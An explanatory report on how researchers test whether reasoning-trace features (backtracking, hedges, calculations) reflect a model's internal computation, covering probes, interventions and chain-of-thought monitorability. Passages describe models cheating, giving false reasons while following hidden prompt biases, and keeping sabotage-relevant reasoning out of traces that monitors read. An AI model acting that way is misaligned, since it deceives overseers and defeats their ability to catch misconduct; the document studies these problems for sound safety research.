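# Which features of a reasoning trace reliably track the model's actual computation

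## Reasoning traces and how they are tested against the model's internals

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long stretch of working before answering. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run to a few thousand words on a hard mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are well-known reasoning models, and researchers favour them because anyone can download their weights and examine their internals.

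A user may skim a reasoning trace to see whether the model misread the question, and a company may use a monitor (a person or a second model that reads traces) to catch a model cheating on a task. Both uses assume that the text is related to how the model reached its answer. Training gives only weak grounds for that assumption, since developers reward reasoning models mostly for correct final answers. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 post on its own experiments that there is "no specific reason" why a trace must accurately reflect the true reasoning process. Some sentences may still follow the computation closely while others are padding, and the only way to tell is to compare the text with what happens inside the model.

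### How a model writes a trace

A language model works in tokens, units of text that can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which one Llama model splits into four tokens. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token's list draw on the lists of earlier tokens, but not later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. Software then adds that token to the end of the input and runs the model again to get the next one.

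A trace is produced by a few thousand of these runs in a row, and every token in it becomes input to the runs that follow. Once a model has written "48 × 31 = 1,488", for example, it can look up 1,488 instead of multiplying again. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes attention components that look back at earlier steps in this way. In a counting task, they focus on "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5". Writing down intermediate results helps because a single run has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. The next run can start from the written result and use all the layers again. However, later computation may also ignore the trace, as *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) points out.

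Models also do a lot of computation that never appears in the text. Pan and colleagues review studies of two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Louvre stands?" These studies found that early layers worked out the intermediate answer (here, France) and later layers used it, without any written step. In other cases, the model skips the intermediate answer and relies on a direct association between the question and the final answer.

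Each output token also carries little information compared with the activations that produce it. The 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, gives figures for GPT-2, a small model by present standards. GPT-2 computes 1,600 numbers per token at each of 48 layers, then outputs one token from a vocabulary of 50,257, a choice that carries less than 16 bits. Attention lets later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so information can pass along a trace without appearing in its words.

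### The passages in question

Suppose a school asks a model which of two suppliers is cheaper for 48 chairs. Supplier A charges £35 a chair with free delivery, and Supplier B charges £31 a chair plus £210 for delivery. The trace might contain any of the following.

| Feature | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Plan | "I'll total each supplier and compare." |
| Calculation | "48 × 31 = 1,488." |
| Backtracking | "Wait, I left out delivery. Back to supplier B." |
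| Sudden realisation | "Oh, the delivery charge flips the result." |
| Reconsideration | "Maybe I should look at A again." |
| Self-check | "Checking: 50 × 31 is 1,550, minus 62 is 1,488." |
| Hedge | "This is probably A, though it's close." |
| Stated confidence | "I'm 90% sure." |
| Stated reason | "I choose A because its total is lower." |
| Cited evidence | "B's quote lists delivery at £210." |

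Papers classify these features differently. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) sorts sentences into eight functions and puts backtracking in the same category as expressions of confusion, "uncertainty management". *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) treats backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations as separate types of inflection point. In both papers a language model assigns the labels, so some of the error in any result about a feature comes from the labelling.

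### From whole traces to single steps

The first tests, in 2023, evaluated whole traces. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put worked examples into the prompt that pointed towards a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its written reasoning gave other explanations and never mentioned the examples. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used ordinary questions. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and cut its reasoning short, planted a mistake in it, paraphrased it or replaced it with rows of dots. How much the answer depended on the text varied widely by task. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The dots didn't improve accuracy and paraphrasing barely reduced it, which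 is evidence against the ideas that reasoning helps only by adding computing time and that its wording contains a hidden code. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no separate view of the model's internal reasoning to compare with the text. Their traces also averaged only four sentences. Two years later, Bogdan and colleagues studied traces averaging 144 sentences. A single score is not much use for a trace that long, so researchers began to score individual steps and sentences.

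### Readouts

A readout turns part of what the model has computed or written so far into something a researcher can score, typically a probability for an answer, such as a 0.8 probability that the answer would be B at that point.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many labeled examples and saves the activation *h* at one layer and one token each time. Without changing the model, the researcher then fits a table of weights *W* and an offset *b* so that softmax(*Wh* + *b*) gives the right label a high probability (softmax converts scores into probabilities). If the probe also does well on fresh examples, the activation contains information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

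A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe was trained to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several other possible explanations. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the label, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. The information may also be left over from earlier processing, and no later layer uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) was already reviewing the method's shortcomings when it was still used mainly to study grammar and other linguistic properties.

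Boppana and colleagues tried to predict a model's eventual answer from a single token's activation at arbitrary points in the trace, but their linear probes did little better than chance. Most tokens in a long trace contain no information about the answer. An attention probe addresses this by using the activations of every token so far. In its simplest form, it learns a vector *q*, scores each token's activation *h*ₜ by the product *q* · *h*ₜ, turns the scores into weights *a*ₜ that add up to one, and classifies the weighted sum Σ *a*ₜ*h*ₜ. Boppana and colleagues trained their probe on randomly chosen opening stretches of traces so that it would work at any length, then applied it at every point of new traces. This produces a curve for each answer option from the first token to the last. The probe is trained to predict the answer the model eventually gave, whether or not that answer was right.

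The logit lens shows which next token a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. A model normally applies its output matrix *W*ᵤ, which converts activations into a score for each token, only after the last layer. The lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's activation *h*, giving *W*ᵤ*h*, so it needs no training. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 is given "We train GPT-3, an aut", and the predicted continuation changes from "oreceptor" in the early layers to "oregressive" in the later ones. The method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, but they often do not. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that it failed to give plausible predictions on some models, and fitted a small correction for each layer instead. A newer relative, the Jacobian lens, estimates how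 strongly an activation pushes the model's present and later output towards a given token. Barez and colleagues consider it better suited to multi-step reasoning, though it is also limited to single tokens.

Forced answering uses Lanham and colleagues' cutting test as a measurement. The researcher stops the trace at some point, adds a phrase such as "The final result is", and records the model's probability for each possible answer. Repeating this at every step gives a curve much like the attention probe's. However, the model still does some computing between the cut and the answer, so a confident forced answer might have been ready before the cut, or the model might have computed it only after the phrase was added.

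Showing that a model has reached an answer before its trace reveals it also requires measuring what the text reveals. Boppana and colleagues gave the same partial traces to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as a text-only monitor. It had to name the answer the text had reached or return "N/A". Without the "N/A" option, a capable monitor might solve the question itself. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the attention probe and forced answering both identify the final answer long before the monitor can.

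### Interventions

Readouts show what information is present. To learn what the answer depends on, a researcher has to change something and run the model again.

The most direct target is the text. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, take one step of a trace, shift its numbers by small random amounts (1,488 might become 1,491), force an answer straight afterwards, and record how far the probability of the original answer moves. They do this against two backgrounds. With the earlier steps intact, the comparison shows whether the answer needs the step. With the numbers in all the earlier steps shifted as well, it shows whether the step can carry the answer more or less alone. Their True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

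TTS = ½ ( |*p*₁ − *p*₁′| + |*p*₀ − *p*₀′| )

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer with the step as written and *p*′ the probability with the step altered; the subscript is 1 when the earlier steps are intact and 0 when they are altered. If altering the step lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.96 with the earlier steps intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 with them altered, the score is 0.205. In a test on the intact trace alone, the step would seem to have almost no effect, because other steps compensate for the change. Zhao and colleagues classify steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative.

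One weakness of editing a trace from outside is that the model might never have written the edited text itself. Lanham and colleagues let their model continue writing after a planted mistake, which gave it a chance to correct the mistake. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that in decision-making scenarios, handwritten insertions had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model had produced itself in the same place.

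In resampling, the model writes the replacement text itself. Bogdan and colleagues cut a trace just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then do the same from just after it, and compare the two distributions of final answers. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They discard continuations in which the replacement sentence means much the same as the original, since those would compare the sentence with itself. A major advantage of the method is that it can capture an early plan's effect on all the reasoning that follows, even if an answer forced right after the plan would still be a guess. However, it takes a lot of compute, because 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences comes to more than 14,000 partial traces for one problem.

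When the model resamples a sentence such as "I should include delivery", it can also drop the sentence but write the same thought two lines later, which makes the thought look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the content no longer reappears, and use the number of attempts to measure the sentence's resilience. Bogdan and colleagues use a method that needs less compute. They leave the text unchanged, block all attention to one sentence, and measure how far the model's predictions for each later sentence shift.

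Steering changes a model's activations directly. Zhao and colleagues average the activations of steps with high scores, subtract the average for steps with low scores, and treat the difference as a direction that represents the model using a step. They then find cases where the model gets the right answer despite an altered step, and add the direction to that step's activations at one layer. If the answer becomes wrong, the model has started to follow the error it had ignored. Subtracting the direction should have the opposite effect.

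Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across layers and positions shows which of them carry the difference between the two prompts.

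Copying an activation from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether it is enough to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results because some models have backup components that take over when the usual one fails, which can make the usual one look unnecessary. Macar and colleagues apply the same logic to text. They generate a trace with a hint in the prompt, paste its opening sentences under the same question without the hint, and check whether the answers still favour the hinted answer.

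### Three meanings of "tracks"

People use the word "tracks" for three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

In one sense, correlation, a passage tracks an internal state if it tends to occur in traces where that state occurs. For example, hedges track uncertainty in this sense if they are common in traces where a probe indicates that the answer is unsettled and rare in other traces. Such a correlation is useful for sorting a large set of traces into more and less doubtful groups.

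A trace can also be tested for timing. If "Wait" marks the moment when the model changed course, the internal change should happen at about that point. Researchers have to choose how close the two must be. Boppana and colleagues look for inflection points within ten steps of a shift, which they define as a change of 20% in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. Other settings changed their results substantially.

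The remaining claim is that the answer causally depends on the passage, which only interventions can establish. Even a passage that affects the answer may not be an accurate report, because it can leave out what prompted the model to write it.

Here is a full trace for the chair problem, with invented test results.

> I'll total each supplier and compare. A: 48 × 35 = 1,680. B: 48 × 31 = 1,488, so B looks cheaper. Wait, I left out delivery. B's quote lists delivery at £210, which makes 1,698. So A is cheaper by £18.

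"Wait, I left out delivery" appears to mark a switch from B to A. In a hypothetical study, a researcher gathers 500 traces on similar purchases and finds such sentences in 60% of those where an attention probe shows the leading answer changing, and in 10% of the rest. The sentence passes the correlation test. It fails the timing test because, in this trace, the probe already showed A leading while the model was writing "48 × 31", before the sentence appeared. It also fails the causation test. When the researcher resamples from the start of the sentence and keeps only continuations without a "Wait", the model goes straight to the delivery charge and ends on A in 96 runs out of 100, compared with 97 when the sentence is kept.

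The results for the line "which makes 1,698" are quite different. Changing the figure to 1,598 and forcing an answer lowers the probability of A from 0.97 to 0.20, so the answer depends on that line. Yet nearly every trace about a purchase contains a similar line, whether or not the probe's prediction fluctuates, so its presence doesn't indicate whether the answer was ever in doubt. The probe's prediction had also settled on A well before the model wrote the figure. This is compatible with the drop in probability, because a model can have an answer ready and still use the number in the text when the two conflict.

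## Three views of what a reasoning trace shows

In the chair example, the answer depended on the line "which makes 1,698" but not on the line "Wait, I left out delivery". Researchers disagree about which kind of line is more typical of real traces. Some think much of a trace is performance, text that resembles deliberation because the model learned from human writing. Others think that on hard problems the model uses the trace as working memory, so part of the computation has to appear in it. An intermediate view is that some features of a trace deserve more trust than others, and that each feature needs its own tests.

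### Much of the trace is performance

The argument that a trace is a performance starts with how developers train reasoning models. In *Position*, a paper against treating traces as thought, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe the training procedure for DeepSeek-R1. A checker scores only the final answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make sequences with correct answers more likely. A model that settles on the right option in its first line and then spends forty lines weighing the other three earns the same reward as one that needed forty lines to decide. The procedure therefore doesn't reward a trace for showing when or why the model reached its answer.

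Kambhampati and colleagues think the human-sounding style of reasoning traces is probably imitation. People working through a problem write "hmm" and "wait a minute", so a model trained on their writing does too. They also point to R1-Zero, an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1 whose traces mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek retrained it on curated English traces to make the text easier to read, and accuracy fell.

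DeepSeek presented R1's "aha moment" as one of its most impressive behaviours. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person says "aha" to mark a sudden change of mind, whereas after a model outputs "aha", the only difference when it computes the next token is that "aha" has been added to its input. But this doesn't rule out a sudden change inside the model before it outputs the word. Activations can change a lot from one token to the next, and a change in which answer the model is most likely to give might have made "aha" a likely next word.

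In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a long trace is a sign of effort. They trained a small model from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, so they knew how much work each maze required. Trace length roughly matched that work on mazes like those in training, but not on some unfamiliar types. Given 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data. However, their model had about 380 million parameters and was trained only on search logs, so the result is weak evidence about a model like DeepSeek-R1.

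Kambhampati and colleagues cite related experiments that trained maze models on traces from other mazes. These models were about as accurate as those trained on the right traces, which suggests that a trace can help a model even if its content is unrelated to the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that relying on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings is unwise until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to internal computation. Many researchers already rely on this correspondence. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces, and 217 made a central claim that depends on the trace reflecting what the model computed.

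Boppana and colleagues offer an explanation, drawn from the philosopher Paul Grice, of why traces can seem sensible and still mislead. In 1975 Grice described four maxims that cooperative speakers follow: they say only what they have evidence for (Quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), stay relevant (Relation), and speak clearly (Manner). Listeners rely on these maxims to infer things the speaker never states. If a colleague says "let me go through the options", they assume she hasn't chosen yet, because otherwise she would have told them.

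Rewarding correct answers encourages relevance and truth, since a false or irrelevant step can lead to a wrong answer. But the reward doesn't fall when a model repeats itself or leaves its conclusion until the last line, so it doesn't encourage brevity or clarity. Boppana and colleagues argue that this is why traces usually stay on topic and avoid blatant falsehoods, yet run long and don't state an answer the model already has. A monitor that reads such a trace as if a cooperative speaker had written it will wrongly conclude that the model is still undecided.

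Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation has limits. DeepSeek-R1's reward had several components, not just a score for the answer. The maxims also explain less well the cases Turpin and colleagues found, where a model followed a bias in the prompt and gave some other reason. A false reason violates Quality, which the reward is supposed to encourage. Boppana and colleagues add that "performative" does not imply deception. Training only requires the trace to be useful to the model, and a reader may need something else from it.

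### The trace is working memory

The opposing argument is based on architecture and holds whatever developers reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. In a transformer, information can move from a later layer back to an earlier one only when the model writes a token and reads it back as input. If a computation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model must therefore write some of the intermediate results into the text.

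The argument applies only to serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. The two products in the chair problem, 48 × 35 and 48 × 31, are parallel work, because a model can compute both at once. An example of serial work is squaring a number, taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeating both steps on the remainder a thousand times. For a suitably chosen large divisor, nobody knows how to skip any of the steps.

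*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a version of this claim. Without a trace, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that reasonably sized circuits of logic gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. With *T* written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. Roughly, it can write down one gate's output at each step and look up earlier outputs when it needs them. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

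Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate how much serial work real models can do between one written token and the next. They count the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, in which each operation needs the previous result. For the smallest Gemma 3 model they analyse, with a billion parameters, the chain is at most

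4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*

operations long, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text adds only eight operations, because attention can combine information from many tokens in parallel. The limit for the 27-billion-parameter version is 11,662. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state directly from token to token, the limit would grow in proportion to the length of the text. These figures are useful for comparing architectures, but they don't show how hard a question must be before a model needs to write anything down. One step of reasoning may take many elementary operations, and a trained model may use far less depth than the limit allows.

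Architectures can also change. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra does part of its reasoning outside natural language. However, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting Astra's computational depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

So far the argument shows only that the text contains information the model uses. A monitor can understand that information only if the model also uses words roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default because models first learn language from human writing, but they warn that further training could erode it if that training rewards only outcomes.

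Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, accept that the trace works as memory but deny that this makes it an explanation. They compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person couldn't solve the problem without the board, but may do most of the calculation mentally and write in private abbreviations. They also describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each from the ones before. The program could store every number with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract ten before each use. Changing an entry would make the later results wrong, so an intervention would correctly show that they depend on it, but someone who took the entries at face value would misread all of them.

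Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might be a code of this kind, but their examples do not show that ordinary traces contain one. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing a trace barely reduced accuracy, which counts against codes that depend on exact wording, at least in the short traces they studied.

Korbak and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. For instance, models that cheat on a task often write something like "Let's hack" first. Future training could remove this habit. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far depends on the habit and how much on models needing to think aloud.

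The distinction matters most when a monitor finds nothing suspicious. A trace with no sign of planning is reassuring if the model could not work out a plan for sabotage without writing it down, but it is much weaker evidence if the model merely tends to write its plans down. Korbak and colleagues concede that even when a task requires a trace, the incriminating part of the reasoning may stay out of it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, give the example of a model diagnosing a patient. The model might need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units but take the patient's age into account within a single run, so age would not have to appear in the trace.

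### Trust depends on the feature

Boppana and colleagues give one of the best arguments that reasoning traces are performative, but they conclude that this depends on the model and on how difficult the task is for it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) criticises earlier tests for judging whole models or whole responses without examining what particular steps do. A reader who takes this view would assess "Wait", a line of arithmetic and "I'm 90% sure" separately, asking what internal state each is supposed to indicate.

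A likelihood ratio gives this question a precise form:

likelihood ratio = P(feature given the state) / P(feature given its absence)

A feature is reliable evidence of a state if it is much more common when the state is present than when it is absent. In the invented study of 500 purchases, sentences like "Wait, I left out delivery" appeared in 60% of traces where the leading answer changed and 10% of the rest, a ratio of 6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a feature with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however convincing it sounds. If the answer changes in 20% of all traces, the odds of a change start at 1 to 4, and finding such a sentence raises them to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

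The ratio also depends on which traces the researcher collects. Suppose a model writes "Wait" in 50% of traces on hard questions and 10% on easy ones, whether or not its answer changes, and the answer changes in 80 out of 100 hard traces and 20 out of 100 easy ones. In the combined set, "Wait" appears in 42% of traces with a change and 18% of those without, a ratio of 2.3. Within each group the ratio is 1. Here "Wait" indicates that the question is hard, so it adds no information about whether the answer changes once the difficulty is known. A feature can also help separate traces with a change from those without, but not show where in a trace the change happens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that "wait" and "but" are among the most frequent markers of deliberation both before and after the answer settles.

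#### Why causal use needs its own test

A likelihood ratio measures correlation, so it can't show whether the model uses a passage. In the purchase traces, totals have a ratio close to 1 as evidence of doubt, but the answer may still depend on them.

Some features may help cause the state they seem to report. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, argue that a model's doubt cannot affect later reasoning until the model writes it down, for example as "Wait, is that correct?" This claim is too strong, because attention also lets later tokens draw on earlier activations. But a written doubt re-enters at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers to process it. If Kim and colleagues are right about written doubt, writing "Wait" could lead the model to recheck its work, which could make the word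 common in traces where the answer changes. To test this, a researcher has to remove or replace the word and see whether the answer still changes.

#### Why silence needs its own test

A high ratio for a feature doesn't make its absence informative. Absence has a separate ratio, which is the probability that the feature is missing when the state is present divided by the probability that it is missing when the state is not. For the delivery sentences this ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44, so the absence of one lowers the chance that a trace contains a change of answer only from 20% to 10%.

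The difference is larger for rare features. Suppose an admission of using a leaked answer appears in 5% of the traces where the model used one and, falsely, in 0.1% of the others. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 50, which makes it strong evidence that the model used a leaked answer. The absence of an admission has a ratio of about 0.95. If the model used a leaked answer in half of all traces, there is still a 49% chance that it used one in a trace with no admission.

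*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) combines the rates into one score by multiplying a monitor's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, by its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly passes. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9 scores 0.54, and so does one with the two figures reversed. An alarm from the first monitor is stronger evidence of misconduct, with a likelihood ratio of 6 compared with 2.25 for the second. The second monitor is better for ruling misconduct out, because its silence has a ratio of 0.17 compared with 0.44 for the first.

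Omissions are also a different kind of fault from false or unused steps. Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful trace: changing its steps must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must come from those steps instead of some hidden factor, the trace must disclose every critical cause, and its reasoning must be sound. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of their paper, argues that it is unreasonable to expect a summary in ordinary language to mention every influence. A trace that omits a hint may still contain accurate steps, but it is little help to a monitor looking for the hint. Researchers can measure how often traces omit an influence only in cases where they know the influence is present, usually because they put it there.

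### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about when the model settles its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) centres its tests on this question. If most of the trace is performance, readouts should identify the final answer long before the trace ends. If the trace is working memory, no readout should reliably find the answer to a long serial problem until the model has written most of the intermediate results. Each prediction could be correct for different questions.

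Backtracking in a trace may mark a real change in the model's answer, or it may only be a borrowed style. If it is only a style, then on problems of similar difficulty it should be about as common when the answer never changes as when it does. Hedges and stated confidence need to be compared with the model's internal uncertainty in the same way.

Interventions can show which steps the model uses. The working-memory argument predicts that altering an intermediate result will often change the answer to a hard problem, while the performance argument predicts that many steps have no effect on the answer. Levy and colleagues' objection would still hold even if the answer depended on every line, because the model can use a line in a different sense from the one a reader would assume.

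Outcome rewards give a model no reason to mention a hint or a bias that influenced its answer, and the necessity argument doesn't apply to anything the model can handle within a single run. Only experiments can establish how often traces omit such influences and whether some kinds appear more reliably than others.

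## Whether the answer is settled before the trace reaches it

Boppana and colleagues tested when a model's answer becomes fixed by applying their attention probe, forced answering and a text-only monitor to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They took questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve. Every question has four answer options.

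### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the model's final answer accurately from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

One MMLU-Redux question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's prediction did not change. The probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout 215 of R1's 522 test traces on MMLU-Redux and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

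To compare the two sets of questions, Boppana and colleagues plot each method's accuracy against the position in the trace, smooth the curves, and measure their slopes at intervals of 5% of the trace's length. They then average

| slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

and call the result the performativity rate. Suppose the monitor's accuracy climbs from 30% to 95% over the trace while the probe's climbs from 85% to 95%. The slopes are 0.65 and 0.10, which gives a rate of 0.55. If both climb at the same pace, the rate is zero. They also calculate the rate with forced answering in place of the probe.

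| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1 the contrast is stark. For GPT-OSS the rate on hard questions is still about half the rate on easy ones.

The rate does not measure a constant lead. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the text would lag at every point. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering did have some lead. At the start of R1's traces, at least one of them had the eventual answer in about 60% of cases, while two independent random guesses would include it in 44%.

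The monitor was also slow by design, because it was instructed to reply "N/A" when in doubt and to treat a review of the options as neutral. A monitor that guessed sooner would probably narrow the gap on MMLU-Redux, though a trace that keeps returning to all four options gives any reader little evidence of the answer.

The probe's accuracy for R1, averaged over all positions in the trace, was 88% on MMLU-Redux and 68% on GPQA-Diamond. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe only on MMLU-Redux, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. Further training on about 20 GPQA questions barely changed the GPQA-Diamond accuracy, and forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same contrast between the two sets.

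The probe might also work out answers itself from information about the question in the activations. An identical probe trained on random labels as a control scored 28%, close to chance. This result is weaker evidence against that possibility than it looks, because random labels give a probe no pattern to learn. Forced answering is again better evidence because the model itself produces the answer.

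### Model size and stopping early

The same question should produce different kinds of trace in a model that finds it easy and a model that finds it hard. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Redux with four smaller models, made by training Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. The probe's average accuracy rose with model size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64%, 72% and 73% at 7, 14 and 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The gap between probe and monitor was also narrower in the smaller models, particularly early in the trace.

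This fits what Lanham and colleagues found with a smaller and a larger model. But the comparison among the middle sizes is weak. The probes failed to find the answer in most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, possibly because their training was unstable. R1 also differs from the smaller models in its architecture and training, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

A probe that identifies the answer early could save a lot of computing. For this to work it has to be well calibrated, which means that predictions made with 90% confidence come true about 90% of the time. R1's probe was well calibrated on both sets of questions, while the one for GPT-OSS was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's traces as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU-Redux, this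 saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond a threshold of 80% saved half of the tokens and also kept 97%. (Their abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% instead, without naming the thresholds.)

The GPQA-Diamond result is surprising because R1's performativity rate there was close to zero. If half of the text is dispensable even on these questions, a low rate can't mean that the model needs its whole trace. The rate is an average over questions, and an average can rise steadily even when the answer becomes predictable abruptly in individual traces, early in some and late in others.

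### Agreement step by step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, by Wenkai Li and colleagues, covers more models and tasks: nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. Its main measure is Belief-CoT Agreement. After each step *t*, the logit lens gives a probability *p*ₜ for the first token of the correct answer, and a text search checks whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the trace so far. The two agree if *p*ₜ is above 0.3 and the answer has appeared, or if neither is the case. The score is the share of steps on which they agree:

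agreement = (steps where "*p*ₜ > 0.3" and "the answer has appeared" are both true or both false) / (all steps)

Suppose a trace has six steps, *p*ₜ passes 0.3 at step 2 and stays above it, and the text first gives the answer at step 6. The two agree only at steps 1 and 6, so the score is 33%.

The average over all models and benchmarks was 61.9%. Li and colleagues then sorted the mismatches with five automatic detectors, which can overlap. Of the detections, 58.0% were what they call confabulated steps, where the lens and the text search disagree and the probability has moved by less than 0.02 since the previous step. They interpret these as text written after the model has committed to an answer.

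They also compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions given DeepSeek's reasoning training. This training had no consistent effect on agreement, which was unchanged at 7 billion parameters, rose by 6 points at 14 billion and fell by 11 points at 32 billion, almost entirely because of one benchmark. The mix of mismatches changed at the largest size. Confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of detections, while confident disagreements between the lens and the text search rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

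#### Tests of whether the later text matters

Li and colleagues ran three interventions. In the first, they took 2,088 traces in which only the confabulated-step detector had fired, cut each one at a step it had flagged, and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. They argue that cutting at the flagged steps shouldn't help if the model still had work to do there.

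This argument is weakened by how the step was chosen. Each trace was cut at the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability. Cutting there should produce more correct answers whether or not the later text matters. The effect also varies by benchmark, and the table lists it alongside the agreement scores.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Agreement: mean of nine models (range) | Accuracy after cutting at a confabulated step, compared with a nearby step |
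|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | planning a path through a graph | 27% (4–37%) | +10.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge | 52% (13–92%) | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 61% (53–74%) | −0.3 |
| PrOntoQA | symbolic logic | 68% (50–91%) | −4.5 |
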